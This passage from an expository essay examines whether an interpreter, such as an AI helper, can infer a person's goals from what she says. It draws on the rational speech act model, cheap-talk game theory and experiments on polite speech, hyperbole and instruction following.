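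### Whether speech escapes the theorem

Ada can't settle the matter by telling us. She could say that she wants things, that she isn't playing out a pattern, and that she would be delighted if her neighbour never needed soup again. But a policy includes everything a person would say, so the interpreter in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already has her answer to every question anyone could ask, and every goal still fits her behaviour.

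Each of the strange explanations fits Ada's words as easily as it fits her visits. If she wants nothing, she says "I want you to be well" because she would say it whatever her goal was. If she wants to do whatever she does, saying it is one more thing she wants to do. If she is malicious and her planner is reversed, she misreports her goal, and when asked whether she is sincere, she says yes, as a sincere person would.

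The interpreter can still learn from other English speakers what the sentence means. But to get from the sentence to Ada's goal, the interpreter must assume that she is sincere. That is a normative assumption like the others, and Ada can't supply it by promising that she means what she says.

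## Models of speech: how the reading rule enters the calculation

Suppose someone asks Ada, "Would you come if the soup did no good?" and she says no. Her answer is true if she is benevolent but false if she is whimsical, because a whimsical Ada would come anyway. It therefore looks like good evidence of benevolence. The strength of that evidence depends on the reading rule, and we can calculate it exactly with Bayes' rule.

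Suppose a sincere Ada says no with probability 0.9 if she is benevolent and 0.1 if she is whimsical. The remaining tenth allows for slips, such as a benevolent Ada who likes to think she would come anyway for the company. An interpreter who starts with even odds then puts the probability that she is benevolent at 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Other reading rules give other results.

| Reading rule | Chance of "no" if benevolent | Chance of "no" if whimsical | Probability of benevolence afterwards |
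|---|---|---|---|
| She speaks sincerely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| She plays the part of a kind neighbour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| She is being ironic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

An interpreter who isn't sure which rule applies can assign a probability to each of the three. If these are 80% for sincerity, 15% for playing a part and 5% for irony, whatever Ada's goal, the chance of "no" is 0.86 for a benevolent Ada and 0.26 for a whimsical one. Hearing "no" therefore raises the probability that she is benevolent to 77%. It also lowers the probability that she is sincere from 80% to 71%, because a sincere, whimsical Ada would probably have said "yes".

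Asking Ada more questions would help only to a limited extent. Suppose she follows one rule throughout, slips at random, and keeps giving the answers that a sincere, benevolent person would. The probability that she is benevolent then rises towards a limit of 83%. This is because a fifth of whimsical Adas are acting or being ironic, and they are exactly as likely to give those answers as the 95% of benevolent Adas who are sincere or playing the part. The limit is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), and it depends entirely on the probabilities that the interpreter gave the reading rules at the start.

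### The rational speech act model

The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 were assumptions. A fuller model would derive them from what the speaker is trying to do, and the best-known one is the *rational speech act* model. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set it out in three layers, where u is an utterance and w is a way the world might be:

Literal listener: P_lit(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)

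Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × log P_lit(w | u))

Pragmatic listener: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

The term ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the sentence is true in w and 0 otherwise, so the literal listener rules out every w in which the sentence is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would make this listener confident of the truth, and α measures how reliably she picks the best one. She is noisily rational, like the choosers in the earlier theorems. The pragmatic listener infers from the utterance what such a speaker must have known.

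In Goodman and Frank's example, a speaker's friend is one of three people. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses and one has neither. The speaker can say "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two people with glasses a probability of 50%. But a speaker whose friend has the hat could identify that friend by saying "hat", so with α = 1 she says "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third. A speaker whose friend has only glasses must say "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the person with only glasses a probability of 75%, which rises to 94% with α = 4.

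The listener has learned more than the sentence says by assuming that the speaker wants to inform him. That is already an assumption about a goal, though a modest one. Goodman and Frank note that people also talk to flirt, insult and comfort, and that a speaker with a different aim needs a different utility in the second equation. They handle uncertainty about the aim by adding a variable s for the type of speaker:

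P_L(w, s | u) ∝ P_S(u | w, s) × P(s) × P(w)

The listener now infers the state of the world and the speaker's aim together. Their example is someone who complains that her kettle cost a thousand dollars. Suppose that one kettle in a thousand costs $1,000 and the rest cost $50. Everyone who pays $1,000 is upset about it, and so is a tenth of those who pay $50. The speaker can name either price, and she is equally likely to want to convey the price or how she feels.

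A speaker who wants to convey the price states the true price. A speaker who is upset and wants to convey her feelings will usually say "a thousand" (91% of the time with α = 1), because hearing it would make a literal listener sure that she was upset. Putting these figures into the equation gives a 98% chance that the kettle cost $50 and she is annoyed about the price. A listener who assumed that she was reporting the price would have to conclude that it cost $1,000. The same calculation gives both what she means by the words and why she is speaking.

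*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the framework as joint reasoning about a speaker's beliefs and communicative goals. These goals are usually small and last for a sentence. The variable s can also cover larger ones, such as Ada's benevolence, but the listener then has to supply the probability of every utterance for every type of Ada. It can cover what the speaker's words mean as well. Goodman and Frank use it to work out how tall someone has to be before a speaker calls him "tall". An odd remark might then come from an odd motive or an odd use of a word, and when it fits both, the listener uses the probabilities P(s) to choose between them.

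### Telling a helper what to do

People often speak to get something done, and an interpreter can use that more directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour towards a robot as choices that are approximately rational for the person's reward function r. Demonstrations, corrections, switching the robot off and spoken instructions all fit the pattern. For an utterance u,

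P(u | r) ∝ exp(β × E[r(ψ(u))])

The function ψ maps each utterance to what the robot would do in response, E averages over the possible responses, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best utterance. A robot that knows ψ and β can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about r from the instruction.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey this literally by standing still forever. But a speaker who wanted it to do nothing would have said so, and the robot can work this out by considering the other instructions the speaker might have given. Jeon and colleagues regard this treatment of language as equivalent to the rational speech act model. The emphasis differs, since the speaker now cares about what the listener does as well as what the listener believes.

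The result depends on ψ. Suppose Ada can tell a helper either "Vaccinate him" or "Don't vaccinate him". As worked out earlier, a benevolent Ada scores 1 a day with the vaccine and a whimsical Ada scores 0. Without it, the benevolent Ada scores 0.82 and the whimsical Ada 0.18. Let β be 10, and suppose she says "Vaccinate him".

| What Ada expects the helper to do | Chance she says it if benevolent | Chance she says it if whimsical | Probability of benevolence afterwards |
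|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Take no notice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Do the opposite | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% |

So ψ is itself a reading rule. It doesn't assume sincerity, because a speaker who expects obedience, and cares about nothing else, has no reason to ask for something she doesn't want. Instead, the interpreter has to assume something about what Ada expects her words to bring about. That assumption will often be easier to defend, since the helper may have told her how it responds to instructions. But a table of what the helper would actually do is only a guide to ψ, because her choice depends on what she thinks it would do.

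*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that a listener who mistakes a speaker's purpose can be misled even if she is entirely helpful. In the paper's simulations, a speaker who knows which mushrooms are good to eat advises a listener who doesn't. She can name a mushroom to pick or give the value of a feature, such as spots. If she cares only about the patch in front of them, she often names a mushroom or exaggerates. An exaggeration such as "Spotted ones are excellent" does no harm in that patch if it leads the listener to the right mushroom. If she is also thinking of patches he will visit later, she gives true descriptions that are useful more generally.

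A listener who knew how far ahead the speaker was thinking could infer more about mushrooms than one who took her words literally. But when she was thinking only of the current patch and he assumed she was teaching him for the future, he did worse on later patches than the literal listener. Sumers and colleagues also tested a listener who inferred both the rewards and how far ahead the speaker was thinking. He drew more cautious conclusions but avoided the worst mistakes. He could do this because every possible speaker wanted to help him and he already knew the literal meaning of each sentence.

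### One equation, several languages

In the rational speech act model, the speaker thinks about a literal listener and the pragmatic listener thinks about that speaker. A clever speaker could anticipate the pragmatic listener, who could anticipate her in turn. AI safety researchers have tried to capture the whole series in a single assumption known as a *communication prior*: the speaker chose her message to make the listener as confident as possible of what she meant. If X is the intended meaning and "M" the message, then

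P(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises P(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M")

P₀ is the literal listener's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quotation marks distinguish the words from the fact they express. The hope is that a machine that hears "I want X" will treat the words as evidence of what the speaker wants, and so recover from badly phrased instructions.

Because P(X | "M") appears on both sides, this is a *fixed-point* equation. A solution is any set of probabilities that reproduces itself when we put it into the right-hand side. There are generally many solutions.

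Suppose Ada makes three soups: tomato and bean, bean and leek, and leek and tomato. She can name only one ingredient to tell her neighbour which soup she means, and each message, such as "It has beans in it", is true of two soups. They could agree that she names the first ingredient on this list, so that "beans" means bean and leek, or the second, so that "beans" means tomato and bean. Both agreements satisfy the equation, and under either one he always identifies the soup. A third solution is for him to treat the two soups that fit her message as equally likely, whatever she says. Then neither of the two true messages about a soup identifies it better than the other, so she has no reason to favour one, and his uncertainty is justified.

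One way to choose a solution is to start from the literal listener and apply the equation repeatedly. With the hat and glasses, this quickly leads to the sensible answer. With the soups, the listener starts at 50% for each of two soups and stays there, although two better solutions exist. Either would be a successful language, but the equation doesn't determine which one a speaker uses, so if Ada uses one and her neighbour uses the other, he will be certain and wrong every time.

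Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, sees an analogy between this kind of layered reasoning and learning what people value. In Grice's example, a driver flashes his headlights and expects the other driver to work out why, so he has a model of her model of him. Steiner counts four layers here. The innermost can be as crude as "he flashes when he thinks my lights need checking", because each further layer builds on the one before. People need only a few layers.

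Values also call for layers, because nobody can read them directly off a brain and they exist only relative to some model of the person. Steiner proposes that an interpreter use the model that people themselves think best, but finding out what they think best requires a model of their preferences about models, and so on. The interpreter could look for a model of people that people, as the model describes them, would endorse, which is again a fixed point. Or it could stop after a few layers, as drivers do, which is why the analogy interests Steiner.

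He also explains where it fails. A driver's model of another driver is smaller than the driver it represents and fits inside his head. With values, each new layer has to contain all of the last one, so the layers grow. People are also inconsistent, and can't hold a complete model of themselves in mind to form opinions about it. The soups suggest a further difficulty. Even if self-endorsing models exist, there may be several, and people might endorse each by that model's own standards.

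### Cheap talk

The speakers so far have mostly wanted their listeners to understand them. In work on *cheap talk*, economists study what happens when speakers may not want to be understood. Talk is cheap when it affects the speaker only through the listener's response. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains this with the example of Sally, whom a company called Rayco wants to hire. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits someone of high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits someone of low ability. Only Sally knows her ability.

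If Sally would be bored by the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the hard job when it is low, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe what she says. If the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability regardless, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Talk can therefore be informative even when speakers are willing to lie for their own benefit, as long as lying wouldn't benefit them in that case.

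A speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can credibly share some of what she knows. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would like Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Errors in either direction bother her equally. She can't credibly state her exact ability, because she would always exaggerate it. But she can credibly say whether it is above or below 0.3. If she says it is below, Rayco estimates it at 0.15, and if she says it is above, he estimates it at 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like Rayco to think it is 0.4, which is midway between these estimates, so she doesn't mind which one she gets. If it is below 0.3, the higher estimate is too great an exaggeration even for her, so she tells the truth. If Sally wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, she couldn't credibly tell Rayco anything about her ability.

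Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions informative talk always amounts to reporting only which of several ranges the truth lies in. When interests conflict completely, no information gets through. Franke, de Jager and van Rooij (2009), in *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, describe a game in which Alice sees how a coin lands and Bob wins at her expense if he guesses correctly. Bob should ignore whatever she tells him. But if a judge may also have declared "share time", and both players win when Bob correctly guesses this, he should believe Alice when she announces it.

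Whether a listener can learn Ada's goal from what she says depends on who the listener is. Her neighbour might well turn away a visitor who treated his illness as part of a game. If so, a benevolent Ada and a whimsical Ada both want him to think them benevolent, like the Sally who wants the better job in any case, and he cannot learn which one she is from "I want you to be well". If she is talking to a helper who will serve whatever goal she has, each Ada wants the helper to know her real goal, so each has a reason to be truthful.

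Shared interests still don't determine what the words mean. In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Farrell and Rabin point out that if there is an equilibrium in which Sally says "my ability is high" when it is, there is another in which she says "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, and another in which she says "my ability is low" when it is high and Rayco understands her perfectly. Swapping the messages doesn't change anyone's job or their reasons for acting as they do. There is also always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores Sally, so she has no reason to make sense. Some games have no other equilibrium, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

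Farrell and Rabin think people avoid these absurd equilibria because they already share a language. A listener starts from the usual meaning and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" Streb and Torrens build the same order into a formal model in *Meaningful Talk* (2013). The receiver first decodes the literal message and then decides whether to believe it.

Giving literal meaning the right weight in a theory is difficult. Franke and colleagues consider penalizing speakers for every false statement. A small penalty leaves the swapped equilibria in place, because both players still do better in them than they would if the speaker used words normally and the listener swapped their meanings. A penalty large enough to remove these equilibria also removes the strategic lying that the theory was supposed to explain. Franke and colleagues prefer to treat literal meaning as the starting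 point for both players' reasoning about each other.

In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) assume less. Speaker and listener share only an order on the messages, so that a higher message never indicates a lower truth. Under a technical condition, if we use this order and repeatedly remove strategies that are never better than some alternative, only the most informative equilibrium remains. In that equilibrium, speakers who like to exaggerate use only the highest messages. If Sally and Rayco had a scale from 1 to 10, Sally would say 9 when her ability was below 0.3 and 10 when it was above. Rayco would understand her, but only by allowing for what people in her position generally want. So even the practical meaning of "9 out of 10" can depend on goals, but these are the typical goals of a group, and a listener can learn about them without knowing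 this speaker's.

### What many speakers can settle

An interpreter may therefore be able to learn what a sentence means from people in general before asking what a particular speaker wants. Suppose "plim" means either that it is raining or that it is dry, and that rain and dry weather are equally common. People use the word truthfully 70% of the time. The rest of the time they have some reason to mislead, and as many gain from a false report of rain as from a false report of dry weather.

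An interpreter who assumes that speakers tell the truth 70% of the time hears "plim" from 20 people, 14 times in the rain and 6 times in dry weather. Each use in the rain multiplies the odds that it means rain by 0.7/0.3, and each use in dry weather divides them by the same amount. The eight extra uses in the rain make the odds about 880 to 1, so the meaning is practically certain. But when a twenty-first speaker says "plim" and the interpreter can't see the weather, the chance that she is telling the truth is still 70%. Listening to another thousand people would make him more certain of what the word means, but not of whether she is telling the truth.

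Both halves of this result depend on the assumptions. If "plim" meant "dry" and people used it truthfully only 30% of the time, the interpreter would expect exactly the same record. He excludes this swapped language by assuming that people tell the truth more often than not. The speakers also need varied goals. If all 20 sold umbrellas, they might say "plim" in any weather, and he would learn little about the word.

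"I want you to be well" is harder to learn than "plim", because nobody can see what Ada wants. But an interpreter can learn the parts of the sentence from how other people use them. They say "I want" before they drink water, eat or board a bus, and they describe someone who has stopped coughing as "well". The interpreter needs a planner to learn this way, though not necessarily one for Ada, because he has to assume that people who ask for water and then drink it usually wanted it.

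*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) shows how far knowing what people are trying to do can help someone learn their language. A speaker knows a destination on a grid of squares and sends a coded message to a listener, who walks there. The learner sees the messages and the moves, but neither the destination nor the starting point. It assumes that the speaker and listener both want the listener to arrive as fast as possible. If the listener moves right twice and then up on a four-by-four grid, the destination must be in the two rightmost columns and the top three rows. Further walks after the same message narrow down the destination.

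In Cope and McBurney's experiment, on a five-by-five grid, a program worked out 12 of the 25 destinations exactly, came within one step of 12 more, and missed the last by two. This is promising for a first attempt, but they gave the program the team's reward function and the policy that produced the moves, so it had both the right goal and the right planner. They also note that a speaker who says "go up" and one who names a square may lead the listener along the same path, so the moves alone don't always show which kind of language the pair use.

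A court case is a less tidy test of the separation. A prosecutor asked a man named Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," he replied. This was true, but Bronston had once had an account himself. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, point out that the prosecutor took the reply to mean no, even though he had evidence of Bronston's account. He didn't have to think Bronston was honest to understand him. Asher and Lascarides conclude that working out what a speaker has publicly committed himself to comes before deciding whether to believe him.

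This supports the separation for plain statements. When Bronston was asked earlier whether he had any such accounts now, he answered "No, sir," which would have been a denial whether or not it was a lie. The hint about the company is harder. A court convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because he had not said that he never had an account. In Asher and Lascarides's model, the prosecutor should count the hint as a commitment only if Bronston is more likely to be cooperating than trying to mislead. A cooperative witness could simply have said no, and Bronston's failure to do so makes it more likely that he was trying to mislead. So an interpreter has to consider the speaker's aims before deciding even what a hint commits the speaker to.

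### When a statement does identify a goal

With enough answers, an interpreter can identify a person's goal if no rival pairing of goal and reading rule gives the same probabilities to everything she might say. Ada's answers fell short of this because a whimsical Ada playing a part and a sincere benevolent Ada would say the same things. To exclude such pairings, the interpreter has to assume that

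- he knows what her sentences mean in her language;
- she knows what she wants, and can judge what she would do in cases she has never faced;
- she has a reason to answer differently if her goal is different.

We can learn the language from other speakers. It is a substantial assumption that people know their own motives, and it belongs with the assumptions about error that no record could establish. The figure of 0.9 in Ada's case comes from this assumption. If she were only guessing about her own motives, both figures would be 0.5 and even a sincere answer would be useless.

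Checks on what people say can give them a reason to answer truthfully. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. In these models, silence is informative. Sellers of the best goods will say so, which leads buyers to think less of anyone who doesn't. Sellers of the next best goods then speak up as well, and so on until only sellers of the worst have a reason to stay silent. Franke and colleagues show that this can break down when the buyer has only a few possible conclusions to draw, since a vague seller may then get the benefit of the doubt. They restore the result by adding a small chance that the buyer takes vague words at face value. A person can't usually prove what she wants in this way. Ada might show that she had asked a doctor about vaccines, but a record containing that inquiry would be more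 informative than the one we started with.

Reputation can also keep speakers honest. Franke and colleagues argue that people gain status by giving useful and accurate information, and that listeners can turn to someone else if they don't get it. This would explain why most talk is honest even though speakers serve their own interests. Reputation protects listeners less when nobody will ever find out whether the speaker told the truth, as in Ada's case.

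That leaves shared interests. Asher and Lascarides prove within their model that the usual rules of cooperative conversation, including sincerity, hold exactly when the preferences of speaker and hearer are aligned. An interpreter would seem to need to know Ada's goal already to tell whether his own agrees with it, which is circular. A helper can avoid this by promising to serve whichever goal she has. It then needs to know only that she believes the promise and cares about nothing but the result, though she might care about something else. A whimsical Ada who tells the helper the truth keeps her visits, worth 0.18 a day to her, but has to admit that she has been visiting a sick man to complete a pattern. If she minds the embarrassment more than she values the visits, she will ask for the vaccine.

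## Experiments with human listeners

In the calculation about Ada's answer, the interpreter gave sincerity, acting and irony the same probabilities whether she was benevolent or whimsical. This simplified the arithmetic, but people don't fully separate what a speaker means from what she wants. For example, they are more likely to hear praise as sarcasm if they think the speaker is unkind. Psychologists have measured effects like this with short stories and puzzles, and compared people's answers with the predictions of formal models.

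### Honest, nice and mean speakers

In *Talking with tact*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) asked 35 people to read 15 stories each. In one, Ann bakes a cake and asks Bob what he thinks of it. Participants read Bob's goal (to be honest, nice or mean) and his reply (that the cake was terrible, bad, okay, good or amazing), then rated how he really felt on a scale of five hearts.

Listeners took an honest Bob at his word. When a nice Bob said "It was good", they concluded that he liked the cake less than an honest Bob would have if he had said the same thing. They made no such adjustment when a nice Bob called the cake bad, perhaps because people don't call a good cake bad to be nice. When a mean Bob said it was amazing, they thought the cake was worse than average.

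The researchers compared these ratings with a version of the rational speech act model in which the speaker weighs informing the listener against making her feel good. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings, and 97% when they left out the mean Bob. It doesn't include sarcasm, so it couldn't explain how people interpreted a mean Bob's praise. The researchers also used the same ratings to estimate how much a "nice" speaker cares about honesty, which helped the model fit them.

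In the reverse task, another 45 people learned what Bob said and how he really felt, then rated how likely it was that he wanted to be honest, nice or mean. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in their ratings. Niceness and meanness are exact opposites in the model, but not in people's ratings. People thought a truthful "amazing" was both honest and nice, while a truthful "terrible" was honest and not especially mean.

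These experiments show that people can use a speaker's goal to interpret words, and can also infer the goal from what was said. But each group of participants had to infer only the speaker's goal or only the speaker's real opinion, because the story included the other. Ann, listening to Bob, would usually know neither his goal nor his real opinion.

### The thousand-dollar kettle

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) gave 120 people stories in which someone has bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop. A friend asks whether it was expensive, and the buyer names a price between about $50 and about $10,000. Participants were not told the real price or the buyer's opinion of it. They rated how likely each of ten possible prices was, and how likely the buyer was to think the item expensive. Two other groups of 30 rated how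 common each price was and how likely a buyer was to find it too high, so that the model could use ordinary people's expectations.

Kao and colleagues compared several models of a listener who hears "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars":

| What the listener thinks the speaker may want | How the listener takes the remark |
|---|---|
| To give the exact price | It cost $1,000 |
| To give the price exactly or roughly | It cost $1,000 or $1,001 |
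| To give the price or express a feeling about it | It probably cost a more usual amount |
| Any of these | Closest to people's answers |

Across all the remarks and prices, the correlation between the last model's predictions and people's average answers was 0.968, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model in the first row included the same information that a buyer who pays $1,000 for a kettle is probably annoyed. It still produced a literal reading of the number, because it left out the possibility that the speaker was trying to express annoyance. This is good evidence against the idea that listeners always work out what a speaker means before they consider why he is speaking.

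Kao and colleagues told another 160 people both the real price and the price the buyer named. For the same real price, participants rated a buyer who exaggerated as more likely to feel that he had paid too much. So listeners largely disregard the amount in a buyer's exaggerated price but infer his feeling from it. The model's correlation with these ratings was only 0.775, but the ratings were noisy. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.833.

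Two papers from 2025 reuse the 2014 price data, so neither is an independent replication. *(RSA)²* proposes a rival model, in which the listener infers whether the speaker is speaking literally, exaggerating, understating or rounding. These rhetorical strategies are rules for interpreting words, and a listener could choose among them without thinking about feelings. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, by Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, uses the human judgments as a standard for language models, which took the prices more literally than people did.

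### Speakers who anticipate the listener

If listeners infer goals from words, speakers can choose their words to influence the inference. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* by asking 202 people to choose a speaker's words. Participants read that Bob had recited a poem, how many hearts, from zero to three, Ann thought it deserved, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They then chose her reply from eight options, which combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

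When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, people tended to choose replies like "It wasn't terrible", which is neither very informative nor much of a compliment. The researchers think people choose it because it shows Bob that Ann cares about both goals when she can't achieve both.

They compared seven models, which covered every combination of three aims: informing Bob, pleasing him, and appearing to have a certain mixture of those two aims. The model with all three accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, but a model without the aim of pleasing him accounted for 96%. A stricter comparison, which penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything, favoured the full model by at least 50,000 to 1. Only the full model predicted the strong preference for "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad". The researchers had registered the test in advance,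 which makes it less likely that they adjusted the model to suit the results.

The participants seem to have managed Ann's image without being asked to. This complicates goal inference, because speakers partly shape the evidence about their own goals. In the model, someone who wants to seem frank should be harsher than someone who simply is frank. Similarly, a person who wanted to seem kind might say "I want you to be well" more often than a kind person would.

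Where people mostly follow custom, a polite phrase may also reveal very little about the speaker's own aims, including whether they mean to be kind. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of what works for the speaker and what the community usually says. Its experiment used an artificial language in which the more effective form and the more common form could differ.

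### Recovering values from advice

The mushroom guides described earlier were simulated. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues gave the job to 119 people, 99 of whom passed the checks on attention and understanding. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 pieces of advice. A guide could see the tourist's current patch of three mushrooms and knew how many unknown patches the tourist would visit next: none, one or three. As in the simulations, the guide could name a mushroom or describe a feature.

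People mostly named a mushroom when the tourist was visiting only one patch, and described a feature when the tourist would visit more. Of the 99 people, 96 used both kinds of advice. The researchers then gave each piece of advice to several listener programs and calculated how well each program would choose in later patches.

| Listener program | Average value of later choices |
|---|---|
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 |
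| Assumes the guide is thinking only of this patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
| Infers how far ahead the guide is thinking | 0.94 |

A program that chose at random would average 0, and one that always picked the best mushroom would average 1.75. The best listener therefore got a little over half of the possible value from a single remark, which is impressive, but it recovered the reward function only partially.

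The listener that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking slightly outperformed the one that knew the tourist's itinerary. Guides didn't follow the theory perfectly, so a guide's words could be a better clue to what she had in mind than the instructions the researchers gave her. Guides also departed from the theory by often giving a feature's true value when an exaggeration would have led the tourist to better mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues think a listener could learn more by expecting this honesty. This honesty may not extend to speakers who could gain by lying, since these guides had no reason to mislead anyone.

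The researchers decided what each mushroom was worth so that they could check the programs' conclusions against the right answer. They told the guides these values, so the guides weren't expressing their own tastes. The experiment shows that a listener can recover values from what people say when those people know the values exactly and want to pass them on.

### "Can you pass me the red key?"

Requests are often unclear until the listener works out the plan behind them. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, using a computer game in which a person and a robot move through a maze of locked doors. The person wants one of four gems, and each door needs a key of its own colour. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available.

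The researchers' program, CLIPS, plans how the person and the robot could best reach each gem together. It then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each plan explains the person's moves and request. For the request, a language model estimates how likely someone following each plan would be to use those words. In this puzzle, CLIPS infers that the person wants the yellow gem, so the robot picks up the one red key that helps reach it. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and the robot fetches both.

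To compare the program with people, the researchers showed 100 participants 15 puzzles each. Participants marked which gems the person might want and how the robot should help. The table gives the correlations between several programs' answers and the participants' average answers.

| What the program uses | Guesses about the gem | Choice of help |
|---|---|---|
| Words and moves (CLIPS) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
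| Words only | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Moves only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| A literal reading of the words | not tested | 0.47 to 0.54 |

The researchers chose the puzzles, and the person often asked for help before moving far enough to reveal much, so the low scores for moves don't mean that actions generally reveal less than words.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, seeing a person's request helped observers at first, but they could eventually learn nearly as much from what the team did. For *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 observers and showed half of them the request. At the start, those who saw it gave the right gem an average probability of 51%, against 23% for those who didn't. By the end, the figures were 94% and 92%. The researchers' model had a correlation with people's judgments of 0.965 with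 requests and 0.925 without. Without the requests as input, the model's correlation with the judgments of people who had seen them fell to 0.87.

People also consider which member of a team should do what. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, report a small experiment that they first presented at a workshop in 2021. They recruited 28 students and analysed the answers of 21. Each student tried to direct a partner to one of several coloured shapes with a single word. Suppose the partner could fetch either of two circles, but a barrier makes the purple one hard for them to reach. The student could fetch the purple circle more easily than the partner could, so "circle" probably means the other one.

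In the simpler puzzles, students used a particular word 91% of the time when the barrier's position made its meaning clear, and 77% of the time when the barrier was elsewhere. A standard rational speech act model, extended to include the effort of walking, predicted the opposite. It never used the word when the barrier made the meaning clear to people, because it allowed for the chance that the partner would take the long route to the wrong circle. In harder puzzles, the barrier made no clear difference to the students' choice of words. So people can use a shared plan to settle what a word refers to, at least when the puzzle isn't too demanding.

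The game also shows that a helper doesn't always have to identify the goal. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program unlocks that one without deciding which gem the person wants. Ada's helper can't do this, because the vaccine serves one of her possible goals and defeats the other.

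### Do people share one interpretive rule?

The models mostly fit people's average answers, but an average can hide disagreement. If half the participants thought "good" meant two hearts when Bob was being nice, and half thought it meant four, a model that predicted three would match the average exactly even though no participant gave that answer.

The maze experiments measured how much participants disagreed. In the CLIPS study, the typical participant's guesses about the gem correlated at 0.85 with the group's average. For a quarter of participants the correlation was below 0.71, so agreement was strong but far from complete. In the earlier study, seeing the request made observers agree more, reducing the standard deviation of their ratings from 0.188 to 0.150. The request also made them more accurate, but only because the researchers had written a sincere one. A request designed to mislead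 might have made the observers agree on the wrong gem.

Most of these experiments also included only people in the United States, so they can't show whether people elsewhere interpret others in the same way. Research on how people explain behaviour suggests there are differences.

By 1984, research had suggested that people tend to overestimate the influence of character on behaviour and underestimate that of circumstances, according to Macmillan's *12.3 Culture*. Psychologists called this the *fundamental attribution error*. That year the psychologist Joan Miller asked people in the United States and southern India to explain everyday actions. She calculated how many of each group's explanations cited the person's character or attitudes, as a share of those that mentioned either the person or the situation. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, the share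 was higher among Americans than among Hindus in India, and the gap was wider for adults than for children. This suggests that people learn part of their rule for interpreting behaviour as they grow up, even if evolution supplies some of it.

In *Culture and Cause*, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng report a similar difference between American and Chinese students. They showed the students cartoons of a blue fish swimming near a group of other fish, sometimes joining the group and sometimes leaving it. Americans tended to explain the blue fish's movements by something within the fish, and Chinese students by something outside it. The two groups differed in how they saw social events but not physical ones. Morris and Peng also compared newspaper coverage of the same crimes, and found that English-language newspapers explained the crimes by the criminal's character more than Chinese-language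 newspapers did.

A difference like this could lead two interpreters to different conclusions from the same act. Suppose one thinks that 80% of kind people and 20% of others would bring soup to an ill neighbour. For this interpreter, seeing someone bring soup multiplies the odds that she is kind by 4. The other thinks that custom leads 90% of kind people and 75% of others to do it, so the same act multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Both could be right about their own communities if custom is stronger in one than in the other, but each could misjudge someone from the other's community.

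Researchers disagree about how deep the difference goes. The National Academies' *Cultural Variations in Cognition* says that the fundamental attribution error does not occur in India, China and Japan. But Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan, who reviewed the evidence, find that people in East Asia also explain behaviour by character, though they give more weight to context and see character as more changeable. As a result, they are less likely to overlook the effect of obvious circumstances. On this account, people in different cultures interpret behaviour using the same basic factors but weight them differently.

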